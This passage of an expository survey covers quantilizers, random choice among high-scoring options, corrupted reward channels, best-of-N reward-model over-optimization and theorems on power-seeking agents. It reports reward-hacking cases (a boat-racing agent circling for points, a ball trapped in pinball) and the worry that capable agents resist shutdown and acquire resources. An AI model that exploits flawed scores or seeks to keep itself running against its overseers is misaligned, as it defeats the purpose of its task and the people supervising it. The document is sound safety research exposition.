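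Later experiments reproduced the switching but not the clear split between easy and hard questions. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, tested 109 students with different lotteries. When they announced the repetitions, switching fell from 38.4% to 27.1% on hard pairs and from 34.3% to 20.4% on easy ones. Part of the drop may have occurred because each pair appeared four times in the first phase and only three in the second, which gave people fewer chances to switch.

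In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli tracked people's mouse movements as they answered repeated questions about which lottery they preferred. They found that 84% of people switched answers when the repetitions were far apart, and 65% did when they came in a row. When the repetitions came in a row, people moved the mouse much more directly after the first answer, which again suggests that they were following a plan. But when the repetitions were far apart, 24% switched even on questions where one lottery was plainly better, so some of the switching must be error.

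Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, survey evidence from other settings. In one experiment, people chose between a fixed sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could set the odds of getting each. On average, they wanted to randomize whenever the fixed sum was between $5.30 and $12. In Germany, a university admissions system asked applicants for several rankings of the same universities, only one of which would count. About 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other, though they had nothing to gain. The wording of the random option also affects how often people choose it. When one researcher labelled it "I am not sure what to choose", people chose it less than 10% of the time. Early results also suggest that people who like randomizing over gains dislike it over losses.

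None of this shows that randomizing served these people well. A student who splits three answers between two lotteries still receives only one of them, so the mixture doesn't spread risk as a portfolio of investments would. In one theory that fits the data, people resemble Zollman's cautious traveller. Under this theory, they are unsure how much they value money at different levels, judge each lottery by the most pessimistic of several views, and mix lotteries so that the result doesn't look terrible on any one view. They would then share the traveller's problem of preferring the mixture to whichever lottery it gives them.

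### When only the options considered are random

A person's choices can look random even if the person always takes the best option in view. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model someone who notices each option *a* with a fixed probability γ(*a*), independently of the others, and then picks the favourite among those noticed. The chance of choosing *a* is the chance of noticing it and missing everything better:

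P(*a*) = γ(*a*) · Π (1 − γ(*b*)), multiplied over every option *b* that the person prefers to *a*.

Suppose a diner prefers the Thai restaurant to the pizzeria, but notices the Thai restaurant only 40% of the time and the pizzeria 90% of the time. The diner goes to the Thai restaurant 40% of the time and to the pizzeria 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time, and otherwise stays at home. Anyone who judged by how often the diner visits each place would conclude that the diner prefers the pizzeria.

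A noodle bar then opens, which the diner ranks between the other two and notices half the time. The diner still chooses the Thai restaurant 40% of the time, since they pick it whenever they notice it. They choose the noodle bar 30% of the time, and the pizzeria's share drops to 27%. The diner used to choose the pizzeria more often than the Thai restaurant and now chooses it less often, though their opinion of each hasn't changed.

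An observer can use this to tell where the randomness comes from. Under a softmax rule applied to everything on offer, a new option takes customers from all the others in proportion, so the ratio between the Thai restaurant and the pizzeria stays the same. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, adding or removing an option affects only the options ranked below it. An observer with enough data can therefore work out both the diner's preferences and the chance of noticing each restaurant. Manzini and Mariotti prove in the version published in 2014 that theirs is the only rule under which these effects run in one direction and don't depend on what else is available.

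The model assumes that noticing one option doesn't make a person less likely to notice another. This is doubtful if only a few options come to mind at a time, as in Phillips and colleagues' model, because a memorable new restaurant would then take the place of others. Limited attention also can't easily explain why students switched between two lotteries, since both were on the screen and the students had seen them seconds earlier. Limited attention better explains choices like where to eat, where people have to recall the options.

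## Random choice as protection against a mistaken score

Choosing at random from the shortlist helps an agent only if its scores might be wrong. A search for the highest score tends to find options with mistaken scores. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, gives the example of a boat-racing video game. A program that learned to play it for points scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, but it lost every race.

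Taylor designed the quantilizer for situations like this. The designer suspects that some high-scoring actions are bad, but doesn't know which ones.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose the score never underestimates an action. Each action then has a *hidden cost*, c(a) = s(a) − v(a), which is zero if the score is right and positive if it is too high. The quantilizer chooses action *a* with a probability Q(a) of at most p(a)/q. Since no hidden cost is negative,

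Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's average hidden cost, and the last sum is the average hidden cost of a random proposal. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is therefore at most ten times that of a random proposal, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The designer only needs to know that the proposals are fairly harmless on average, not which actions have hidden costs.

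MIRI suggests weighting the proposals by how likely a person would be to take each action. Spreading some other fatal illness might score well for a system meant to reduce cancer deaths. People almost never do that, so the action would be rare among the proposals, and the quantilizer would be at most 1/q times as likely to choose it as a random draw from the proposals would be.

A quantilizer also achieves the highest average score of any rule that keeps the average hidden cost within 1/q times that of the proposals, wherever the hidden costs turn out to be. Such a rule cannot choose any action a with a probability above p(a)/q, because it would break the limit if a were the only action with a hidden cost. Within these caps, the average score is highest when the top-scoring action gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which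 is how a quantilizer assigns them.

Best-of-10 has the same cap as a draw from the top tenth, so it guarantees the same limit on hidden harm, but its average score is lower.

The guarantee also shows how to choose q. If C is the average hidden cost of the proposals, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its average score minus C/q. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so that the top fraction q has an average score of 10 − 5q. The guaranteed value is then

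10 − 5q − C/q,

which is highest at q = √(C/5). With C = 0.05, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 9, compared with 4.95 for acting on a random proposal. If C is really 0.5, the same q guarantees only 4.5, no more than a random proposal does. The designer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of C, which is hard to get for costs that are hidden.

### When the loophole is a disaster

In the earlier example with ten equally likely actions, the top-scoring action had a true value of 0. Suppose its true value is −50 instead, and the other nine scores are still right.

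| Rule | Chance of the bad action | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one random proposal | 10% | −0.5 |
| Best-of-2, with replacement | 19% | −4.25 |
| Random pick from the top three | 33% | −11 |
| Always take the top score | 100% | −50 |

The bad action has a hidden harm of 60, so a random proposal has an average hidden harm of 6. A random pick from the top three has an average hidden harm of 20, which is 6/0.3, the most the guarantee allows. Subtracting 20 from its average score of 9 gives −11. The quantilizer therefore does much worse than an agent that acts on its first random proposal, even though the guarantee holds.

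Picking from the top three does better than a random proposal only if the bad action's true value is above −5. A longer shortlist can still do better when the action is worse than that, but no shortlist does if the action's true value is −35 or lower.

The quantilizer does much better when the bad option is rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a text generator with three possible outputs:

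| Output | Probability | Score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The score looks useful because it correctly ranks the two common outputs, but an agent that maximizes it always chooses C, the worst of the three. Without selection, the average acceptability is 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.51 chooses A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time, for an average of 0.88. The average falls to 0.80 at q = 0.1 and to 0.70 at q = 0.05. At q = 0.02, the quantilizer always chooses C.

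A designer who knows only the average hidden cost gives up some score by discarding the highest scorers too, and gets no better guarantee. In the ten-action example, picking at random between the actions that score 8 and 9 would average 8.5, but we can choose that rule only because we know which score is wrong. If the error were on the 9 instead, the same rule would average −21. Skipping the top action makes more sense if there is reason to think that errors grow with the score. Other assumptions, such as a limit on the average squared error, lead to other rules.

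### Errors where the agent wants to go

Everitt and colleagues study an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each. In some states the observed reward is corrupt, meaning it differs from the true reward. They measure *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knows the truth. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average regret per step does too.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves that no strategy can be relied on without some assumption about the errors in the reward. For every world the agent might be in, there is a mirror world where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the agent observes exactly the same thing, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. For example, a household robot might get a high reward for standing in the shower, perhaps because water has short-circuited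 its sensor. It can't tell from the reward alone whether that reward is wrong or the one for baking cakes is.

They then assume that at most a share x of the states are corrupt and that good states are common, meaning that for any level t, at most a share t of the states have a true reward below t. At least half the states therefore have a true reward of 0.5 or more. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there. Even under these favourable conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1. An agent that reasons about which rewards might be corrupt can do just as badly, because it still settles on one observed reward, and a corrupt state may give that reward.

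The quantilizing agent introduced earlier picks at random from a list of the states with an observed reward of at least t. The list contains at least a share 1 − t of all states. In the worst case, every corrupt state is on the list and has a true reward of 0, and every other state on the list is worth only t. The agent's expected true reward is then at least

t · (1 − x/(1 − t)).

This is highest at t = 1 − √x, where it equals (1 − √x)². The regret is therefore at most 1 − (1 − √x)².

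If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent should set its threshold at about 0.97. With 1,000 states, at least 32 meet it, and at most one of those is corrupt. The regret is at most about 0.06. This bound rises to 0.19 when 1% of the states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10% are.

Everitt and colleagues point out that randomizing would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random, because the agent's favourite state would be no more likely to be corrupt than any other. They compare the problem to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few orderings. Shuffling a list first protects against those orderings, but it is unnecessary if lists already arrive in random order.

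The random draw protects the agent much as Ann's coin flip protects her in matching pennies. A search for the highest score will find the lagoon in the boat race as reliably as if an opponent had put it there as a trap, although nobody did. Circling there scored only about 20% more than winning. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilizing agent could give up about that much score and then choose from a large range of winning strategies.

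### Why other random rules fail

A softmax or epsilon-greedy agent also chooses at random, but Everitt and colleagues show that this randomness may not help. Suppose an agent has 100 actions. One leads to a good state whose observed and true rewards are both just below 1. The other 99 lead to the same corrupt state, which has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

Epsilon-greedy usually takes one of the 99 actions that lead to the corrupt state, because they have the highest score. When it picks at random, it still has a 99% chance of taking one of them. Softmax gives each of these actions slightly more probability than the good one, so it also ends up in the corrupt state almost every time. The quantilizing agent picks between the two states rather than the 100 actions, so it reaches the good state half the time.

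They also tested the agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles were really worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the long-run reward of each action, here with epsilon-greedy exploration. After a million steps, the average true rewards over 100 runs were:

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
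|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, bar at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, bar at 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both bars admit only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. An agent that picks uniformly among them should earn 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72. Most of the results are close to that, but the agent with one goal and the higher bar earned far less, and it isn't clear why. Individual runs also varied a lot, because each agent stays on whichever tile it drew. Even with four goals, an agent that draws the corrupt tile spends the rest of its run there.

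### When another rule has the better guarantee

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that the score never underestimates an action. Carey dropped that assumption in a model where the proposal distribution comes from people demonstrating a task. The implicit reward is the part of the true value that the score leaves out, and the demonstrations are adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The reasoning is that people may forget to mention something they care about, but they shouldn't often violate it themselves.

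The best guarantee depends on how good or bad the implicit reward of a single action can be:

| Possible implicit reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0, but may be very negative | Quantilizer | Its average score minus k/q |
| Never below −c, but may be very positive | Top-scoring action or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Top score minus c, or the demonstrations' average score minus k |
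| No limit either way | Imitation | The demonstrations' average score minus k |

Imitation here means copying the demonstrations without any filter.

In the second case, a compromise between maximizing and imitating can be worse than both. With the same ten actions, c = 4.5 and k = 0.5, the top-scoring action is worth at least 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and imitation is worth at least 5.5 − 0.5 = 5. A random pick from the top three does worst when all three have an implicit reward of −4.5 and low-scoring actions have enough positive implicit reward to keep the overall average at −0.5. The pick is then worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 on average.

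If there is no limit on how wrong the scores can be, a large hidden benefit can offset an equally large hidden disaster in the average. Suppose ten actions are scored from 1 to 10, but the action that scores 10 is really worth −50 and the action that scores 1 is really worth 61. The errors of −60 and +60 cancel out, so a random proposal is still worth 5.5 on average, and checking the average outcome of the proposals would not reveal the errors. A random pick from the top three can include the disaster but not the hidden benefit, so it is worth −11 on average.

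MIRI notes Taylor's own finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Everyday actions might fit this description if they have large, unpredictable consequences, some very good and some very bad. The guarantee is more useful for a limited task in which actions could have disastrous hidden effects but not extremely good ones.

Carey also considers a more common way to combine imitation with optimization, in which the agent maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to the demonstrations. This agent may still choose the same action every time. If people took that action once in a million demonstrations, the agent makes it a million times more likely, and the hidden harm can grow by the same factor. When the range of actions is continuous, there is no limit to how much the harm can grow.

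### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score:

| Task | Score | What the optimizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley to a finish line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Make a robot hop forward | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept bouncing | 380 |

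Each quantilizer learned to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, with cut-offs ranging from the top half to the top hundredth. The optimizers learned by trial and error to maximize the score.

The quantilizers achieved a higher true value than the optimizers in all three tasks, but they had less success against plain imitation. In the hopping task (Hopper), the quantilizer that copied only the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than imitation, but those that copied a larger share barely improved on it. In the driving and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true for the optimizers but not for the imitators.

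Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to Pinball, because trapping the ball could only lower the true value. The quantilizer did best in Hopper, where the guarantee did not apply. In the Hopper demonstrations, leaning forward went together with good hopping, so the top-scoring demonstrations were better examples to copy.

Carey suggests that quantilizers may do worse in practice than in theory because they learn from only a sample of demonstrations, and the network copies those imperfectly. The small number of demonstrations may also matter, since the top 1% contains only about 38 in Hopper, nine in the driving task and four in pinball. The experiments used only five training runs for each quantilizer, so they are better evidence that maximizing a bad score fails than that quantilizing is the best alternative.

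### Are the proposals safe?

The guarantee is relative to the proposals, so a quantilizer can be dangerous if its proposals are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists quantilizers among the methods that limit how hard an AI system optimizes. The intuition behind these methods is that it takes more optimization to find a way to exploit a flaw in the reward than to find the intended behavior. This is plausible when the exploit needs a long and unusual sequence of actions, but it was false in the ten-action example, where the loophole was as easy to propose as anything else.

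A language model is an obvious source of proposals because it imitates human writing. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that quantilizing such a model would help much, because any increase in the model's power also makes it more dangerous and takes a lot of computing to achieve. Suppose one output in a million is disastrous. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer could produce a disaster as often as once in 1,000 outputs, and it must generate about 1,000 candidates for each output it uses.

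One reply is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the models that supply their proposals. If one proposal in ten is good enough, q = 0.1 suffices, and the chance of disaster rises to at most one in 100,000. Designers could also reduce the computation by training a second model to imitate the filtered outputs, though that model would be another imperfect copy, like the ones in Carey's experiments.

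This reply works for tasks that the original model can nearly do already. A task that it would complete once in a billion attempts needs a q of around one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows almost anything. The reply also assumes that the original model is safe, but a few thousand outputs are too few to confirm that a disaster has a probability of one in a million.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. One practical difficulty is that the proposals must be both safe and good enough for a mild filter to find one that does the task.

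### Many routes to the same mistake

A random pick from a shortlist gives little protection if the shortlist contains several versions of the same bad option. Suppose the loophole in the ten-action example comes in five versions that look different but do the same thing. If a designer lists all 14 actions and makes them equally likely, the loophole accounts for 36% of the proposals instead of 10%. It then fills the top 30%, so the quantilizer chooses it every time.

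If the five versions instead share the loophole's original 10%, they still take up only a third of the top 30%. The number of versions therefore matters only if it changes the total probability that the proposal distribution gives the loophole. A distribution based on what people do is less vulnerable than a list in which every entry counts equally, because describing an action in five ways doesn't make people take it five times as often.

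The problem becomes harder when the agent chooses among whole policies, which are rules for what to do in every state. Everitt and colleagues point out that there might be countless ways to reach a single corrupt state, and every policy that passes through it would score well. Choosing at random among the top policies would then only change how the agent reaches the corrupt state.

One proposal is to group policies by the states that supply their reward. The agent collects policies that earn their reward from separate sets of states, picks one of those states at random, and follows the policy that earns reward there. A policy that earns reward from many states is therefore more likely to be chosen than one that relies on a single state. This is deliberate, because it is very unlikely that all of those states are corrupt.

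Everitt and colleagues offer this only as theory, since the agent would have to evaluate every policy and then solve a hard grouping problem. The guarantee is also weaker than before, because an agent that has to travel between rewarding states spends only a small share of its time in them and so can set only a low threshold.

### Repeating the rule

An agent that quantilizes each step separately can make a disaster far more likely than the limit for a single choice allows. Suppose it types a five-digit code one digit at a time, and all ten digits are equally likely to be proposed at each step. With q = 0.1, it always types the highest-scoring digit. If one of the 100,000 possible codes is disastrous and its digits score highest, the agent types that code every time, whereas random typing would produce it once in 100,000 attempts on average. Each step makes a digit at most ten times as likely,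 but over five steps these factors multiply to 100,000.

The agent could keep the total factor at ten by using a larger q at each step. Over five steps it would need q = 0.63, a weak filter that discards only the worst 37% of digits each time. Over 100 steps it would need q = 0.977.

The agent could instead score whole sequences and draw one from the top tenth. The factor is then ten however long the sequence is. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length, and an agent following a fixed sequence can't respond to what happens along the way. Quantilizing over policies solves the second problem, since a policy specifies a response to whatever happens, but there are even more policies than sequences.

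Step-by-step quantilizing is safe if the hidden harms of the steps add up and each step's harm doesn't depend on the other steps. At every step, the quantilizer's average harm is then at most 1/q times that of the proposals, so its average total harm is also at most 1/q times theirs. The code breaks this condition because only the complete sequence of digits does any harm.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends this idea to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of problems in which actions change what the agent faces next. The paper models the hidden harm as an unknown penalty in the reward, under a similar assumption that harms are independent. Kosoy shows that the best policy needs to consider only the current situation. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds this policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computing required doesn't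 grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

This answers much of the computational objection but keeps the assumption about harm. That assumption fits a cleaning robot that might break one dish after another better than it fits an agent writing a computer program, which can be harmful as a whole even if each line is ordinary.

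### A small optimizer in disguise?

A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q of options performs about as well as an optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits. For example, suppose a program prints a fixed list of 1,024 random proposals, and an optimizer gives the number of the best one. The number takes ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and that proposal will usually score about as well as one drawn at random from the top thousandth.

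Critics have used this equivalence against quantilizers. Many researchers doubt that restricting the output of a highly capable system would make it safe, because even a short message, such as an instruction to run an existing dangerous program, can do great harm. If quantilizing is such a restriction, the same doubts apply to it.

But the equivalence concerns scores, and two rules with the same score can differ greatly in the harm that the score doesn't measure. With a fixed list, the optimizer chooses the same option every time, even if that option is a loophole. If the program prints a new list each time, the optimizer becomes best-of-1,024, which has a guarantee like the quantilizer's.

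The protection therefore comes from fresh randomness and from limiting how much the agent selects. It matters little whether the randomness enters through the proposals or the final draw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that whether best-of-N finds a rare exploit in practice depends on the exploit's probability under the original model and on the number of draws. If that probability is one in a million, the chance of drawing the exploit at least once is about 0.1% in 1,024 draws and 63% in a million.

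An agent that has drawn a large sample can still benefit from not always taking the highest-scoring option. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) considers robots that choose among 75 candidate actions. As the number of candidates grows, the highest score is increasingly likely to be an overestimate. If the choice is spread over several high-scoring candidates, the robot's action doesn't depend on a single overestimated score. Unlike a quantilizer, soft selection of this kind doesn't need a sharp cut-off for which options to keep.

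### Do quantilizers seek power?

Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable agent will try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because doing so is useful for almost any goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that this tendency can persist even when the agent chooses at random from good options.

The simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent, in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best outcome is one of the fruits, so an agent that maximizes value goes right. Right is the more common choice simply because it leads to more of the outcomes.

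A quantilizer that treats the three outcomes as equally likely proposals behaves similarly. With q = 1/3, it takes the best outcome, as the maximizer does. With q = 2/3, it picks evenly between the best two. It always survives in the two orders where death is worst and has an even chance of surviving in the other four, so death is never more likely than survival. With q = 1, it picks evenly among all three outcomes, whatever its goal, and survives two times in three.

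Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, a quantilizer favours the larger set for at least n times as many goals as it favours the smaller one. The goals counted are those that result from swapping the values of outcomes. The same holds for best-of-N, softmax, satisficing and even an agent that tries to get the worst outcome. Staying active and keeping options open usually give access to more outcomes, so all these agents tend to do both.

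This is consistent with the quantilizer's guarantee. The theorem for quantilizers assumes that every outcome is equally likely under the proposal distribution, so most proposals already involve staying alive. If the proposals come from human behaviour and people rarely seize resources, the theorem doesn't apply, and the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to seize them as people are.

MIRI gives a similar answer to the worry that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any good-enough result, might build a maximizer to do the work for it. A satisficer might well do this, because building a maximizer is often an excellent way to reach a target. A quantilizer would rarely build one if its proposals seldom include doing so.

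Both answers depend on how common the dangerous action is among the proposals. People ordinarily keep their options open by saving money, gaining allies and keeping a spare key, and a quantilizer that imitates people will do such things too. These habits are harmless in most people, but a far more capable agent might take them much further. Turner and Tadepalli caution that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. Their theorem is based on the number of goals and doesn't account for which ones designers are likely to choose. An agent whose goals match people's interests might also keep itself running for good reasons.

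## What happens when selection on a learned score is pushed too far

In the ten-action example, one score was badly wrong and the other nine were right. But learned scores tend to be slightly wrong for every option, so the option with the highest score is often one whose error is large and positive. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated what the item was worth.

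Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is error. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates scores about 2.5 above the mean, but its true value is only about 1.25 above the mean. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Drawing more candidates therefore widens the gap between score and true value, but the true value of the selected option still rises. In *over-optimization*, which is worse, true value falls while the score keeps rising.

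### The first measured curves

Developers often score a language model's answers with a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Measuring over-optimization requires people's judgments of thousands of selected answers, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers with the smaller models, and treated the large model's scores as the answers' true value.

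For best-of-N, true value followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the model's usual output, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline can be slow. If the peak comes at N = 150, the gain disappears at about N = 26 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a test that went up to 60,000.

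Larger reward models and more training data both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much selection a given amount of data can support. In their model, true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the score comes from M comparisons, a share p of the possible answers being relevant to any one question. No selection rule with a KL divergence of at most K can then gain more than

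σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Stronger selection therefore stops helping once K reaches roughly log(pM). For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The maximum gain grows far more slowly. If every comparison is relevant, increasing their number from 600 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by less than 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, with up to 8,192 candidates per question. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. But for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

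### Which errors make true value fall

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain when the decline happens. Let Q(u) be the average true value of options whose score is at percentile u. Best-of-N gives each percentile the weight N·u^(N−1), so its expected true value is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

V can fall as N grows only if Q falls over some range of scores, and a fall confined to the very highest scores matters only when N is large. At N = 64, nearly half of all choices come from the top 1% of scores, so a flaw confined to that 1% can ruin the result while hardly affecting the reward model's average accuracy.

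Whether Q starts to fall depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half the options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and each score is the option's worth plus an independent error. The table shows the odds that an option with a given score is good rather than bad.

| Errors | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | True value of best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 90 | 13,000 | Rises towards 1 |
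| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off at 0.73 |
| Heavy-tailed, density falling with the cube of the error | 2.0 | 1.4 | Returns to 0.5 |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a good option. With heavy-tailed errors, the two are about equally likely, so an extreme score is little evidence of quality and best-of-N ends up no better than a random proposal. It can do worse than random if errors are larger for bad options than for good ones, because the highest scores then come mostly from bad options with large errors in their favor. This can happen even if all the errors are normal.

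Gui and colleagues also examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all of them were in writing code. In a separate test with 256 answers to each maths problem, they showed the reward models only the answers, without the question. One model's best N dropped from 64 to 4, and the share of correct answers fell by six percentage points from there to N = 256. Over-optimization is therefore far from inevitable at modest N, but we can't infer from results with 32 answers what would happen with 10,000.

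### Finding the threshold

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where further selection starts to reduce true value the *hacking threshold*. They state a theorem that, for best-of-N and similar rules, true value changes direction at most once as selection increases. The theorem, which would make the threshold easy to find, is too general as stated. Suppose options are worth 1 if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. V(N) then rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, that V changes direction no more often than Q does, so stopping at the first decline is safe if Q has a single peak.

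Khalaf and colleagues study two alternatives to plain best-of-N. *Soft best-of-N* adds a final draw:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate a probability proportional to exp(λ · score).
3. Pick one at random with those probabilities.

At λ = 0 this is a random pick from the sample, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. The agent has to set both N and λ. *Best-of-Poisson*, their own proposal, needs only one setting, μ:

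1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and add 1.
2. Draw that many candidates.
3. Take the one with the highest score.

All the randomness comes before the choice, but the result is almost the same as a softmax over everything the model might write. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chosen option's score has density (μx + 1)·e^(μ(x−1)). A softmax rule with the same average score has a KL divergence at most 0.007 lower.

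The HedgeTune method chooses λ, μ or N using a collection of answers that have both a score and a trusted measure of true value, such as a more expensive judge's verdict. It converts the scores to percentiles, calculates how the expected true value would change if the setting rose slightly, and looks for the setting where that change is zero. For soft best-of-N, this is the point where, among the answers the rule would choose, those with higher percentiles no longer tend to have higher true value. In the example above, a search for zero change could also return N = 45, the worst point on the curve.

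In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the scores so that, among the highest-scoring answers, a higher score meant a lower true value. When they altered only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true value than plain best-of-N from around N = 50. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, flipping a quarter of the labels in some runs. Where over-optimization appeared, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ kept true value at its peak. Where the score was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the score.

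### When to distrust a high score

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what can be guaranteed if the designer knows only the score's average squared error, ε², over the model's ordinary answers. They compare best-of-N with some better way of answering, and let C measure how far that better way departs from the model's usual output. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

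C/N + ε·√N.

The C/N term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The ε·√N term grows because best-of-N can make a badly overrated answer up to N times as likely. A rare overrated answer, like the one-in-a-million exploit described earlier, hardly affects the average error but will probably appear in a large enough sample.

The best compromise is an N of about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about (C·ε²)^(1/3). No method can guarantee a regret lower than about ε·√C. If C is close to 1 and ε is 0.01, the two regrets are roughly 0.05 and 0.01.

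Best-of-N can close this gap if the better way of answering makes no single answer much more likely than the model does. This is often true when answers are either right or wrong. If a fifth of the model's answers to a maths problem are correct, an ideal selector makes each correct answer five times as likely, and best-of-N can come close to that with a small multiple of five candidates.

For other cases, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. The designer chooses a number β, which sets how cautious it is.

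1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the bar c at which the average of max(0, (score − c)/β) over the sample is exactly 1.
3. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − c)/β). Answers below the bar get zero, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.
4. Go through a sample of answers in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible. Return the first one accepted.
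5. If none is accepted, return one additional random answer.

These clipped linear weights give the highest average score after subtracting a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence. β controls how hard the agent selects, whereas in best-of-N, N controls both that and how many answers the agent considers. The guarantee therefore doesn't deteriorate as N grows, and with the right β it is within a constant factor of the best possible.

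In the ten-action example, a β of 1.5 puts the bar at 5, so the actions scoring 6 to 10 get probabilities of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. The agent picks the worthless top action a third of the time, the same as when it picks at random from the top three. Its average true value is 5.33, compared with 5.67 for the top three, because it sometimes picks a 6 or a 7. Clipped linear weights are not the best choice when the aim is to cap how much more likely any action becomes.

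### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism leaves the score alone and limits how strongly it can influence the choice. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative, because it holds back every unusual answer alike, including good ones. They correct the score instead:

1. Take the internal representation that the reward model computes for each answer.
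2. Train a small network to predict that representation, using ordinary answers from the language model.
3. For each new candidate, measure how badly the network predicts it. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike those in training.
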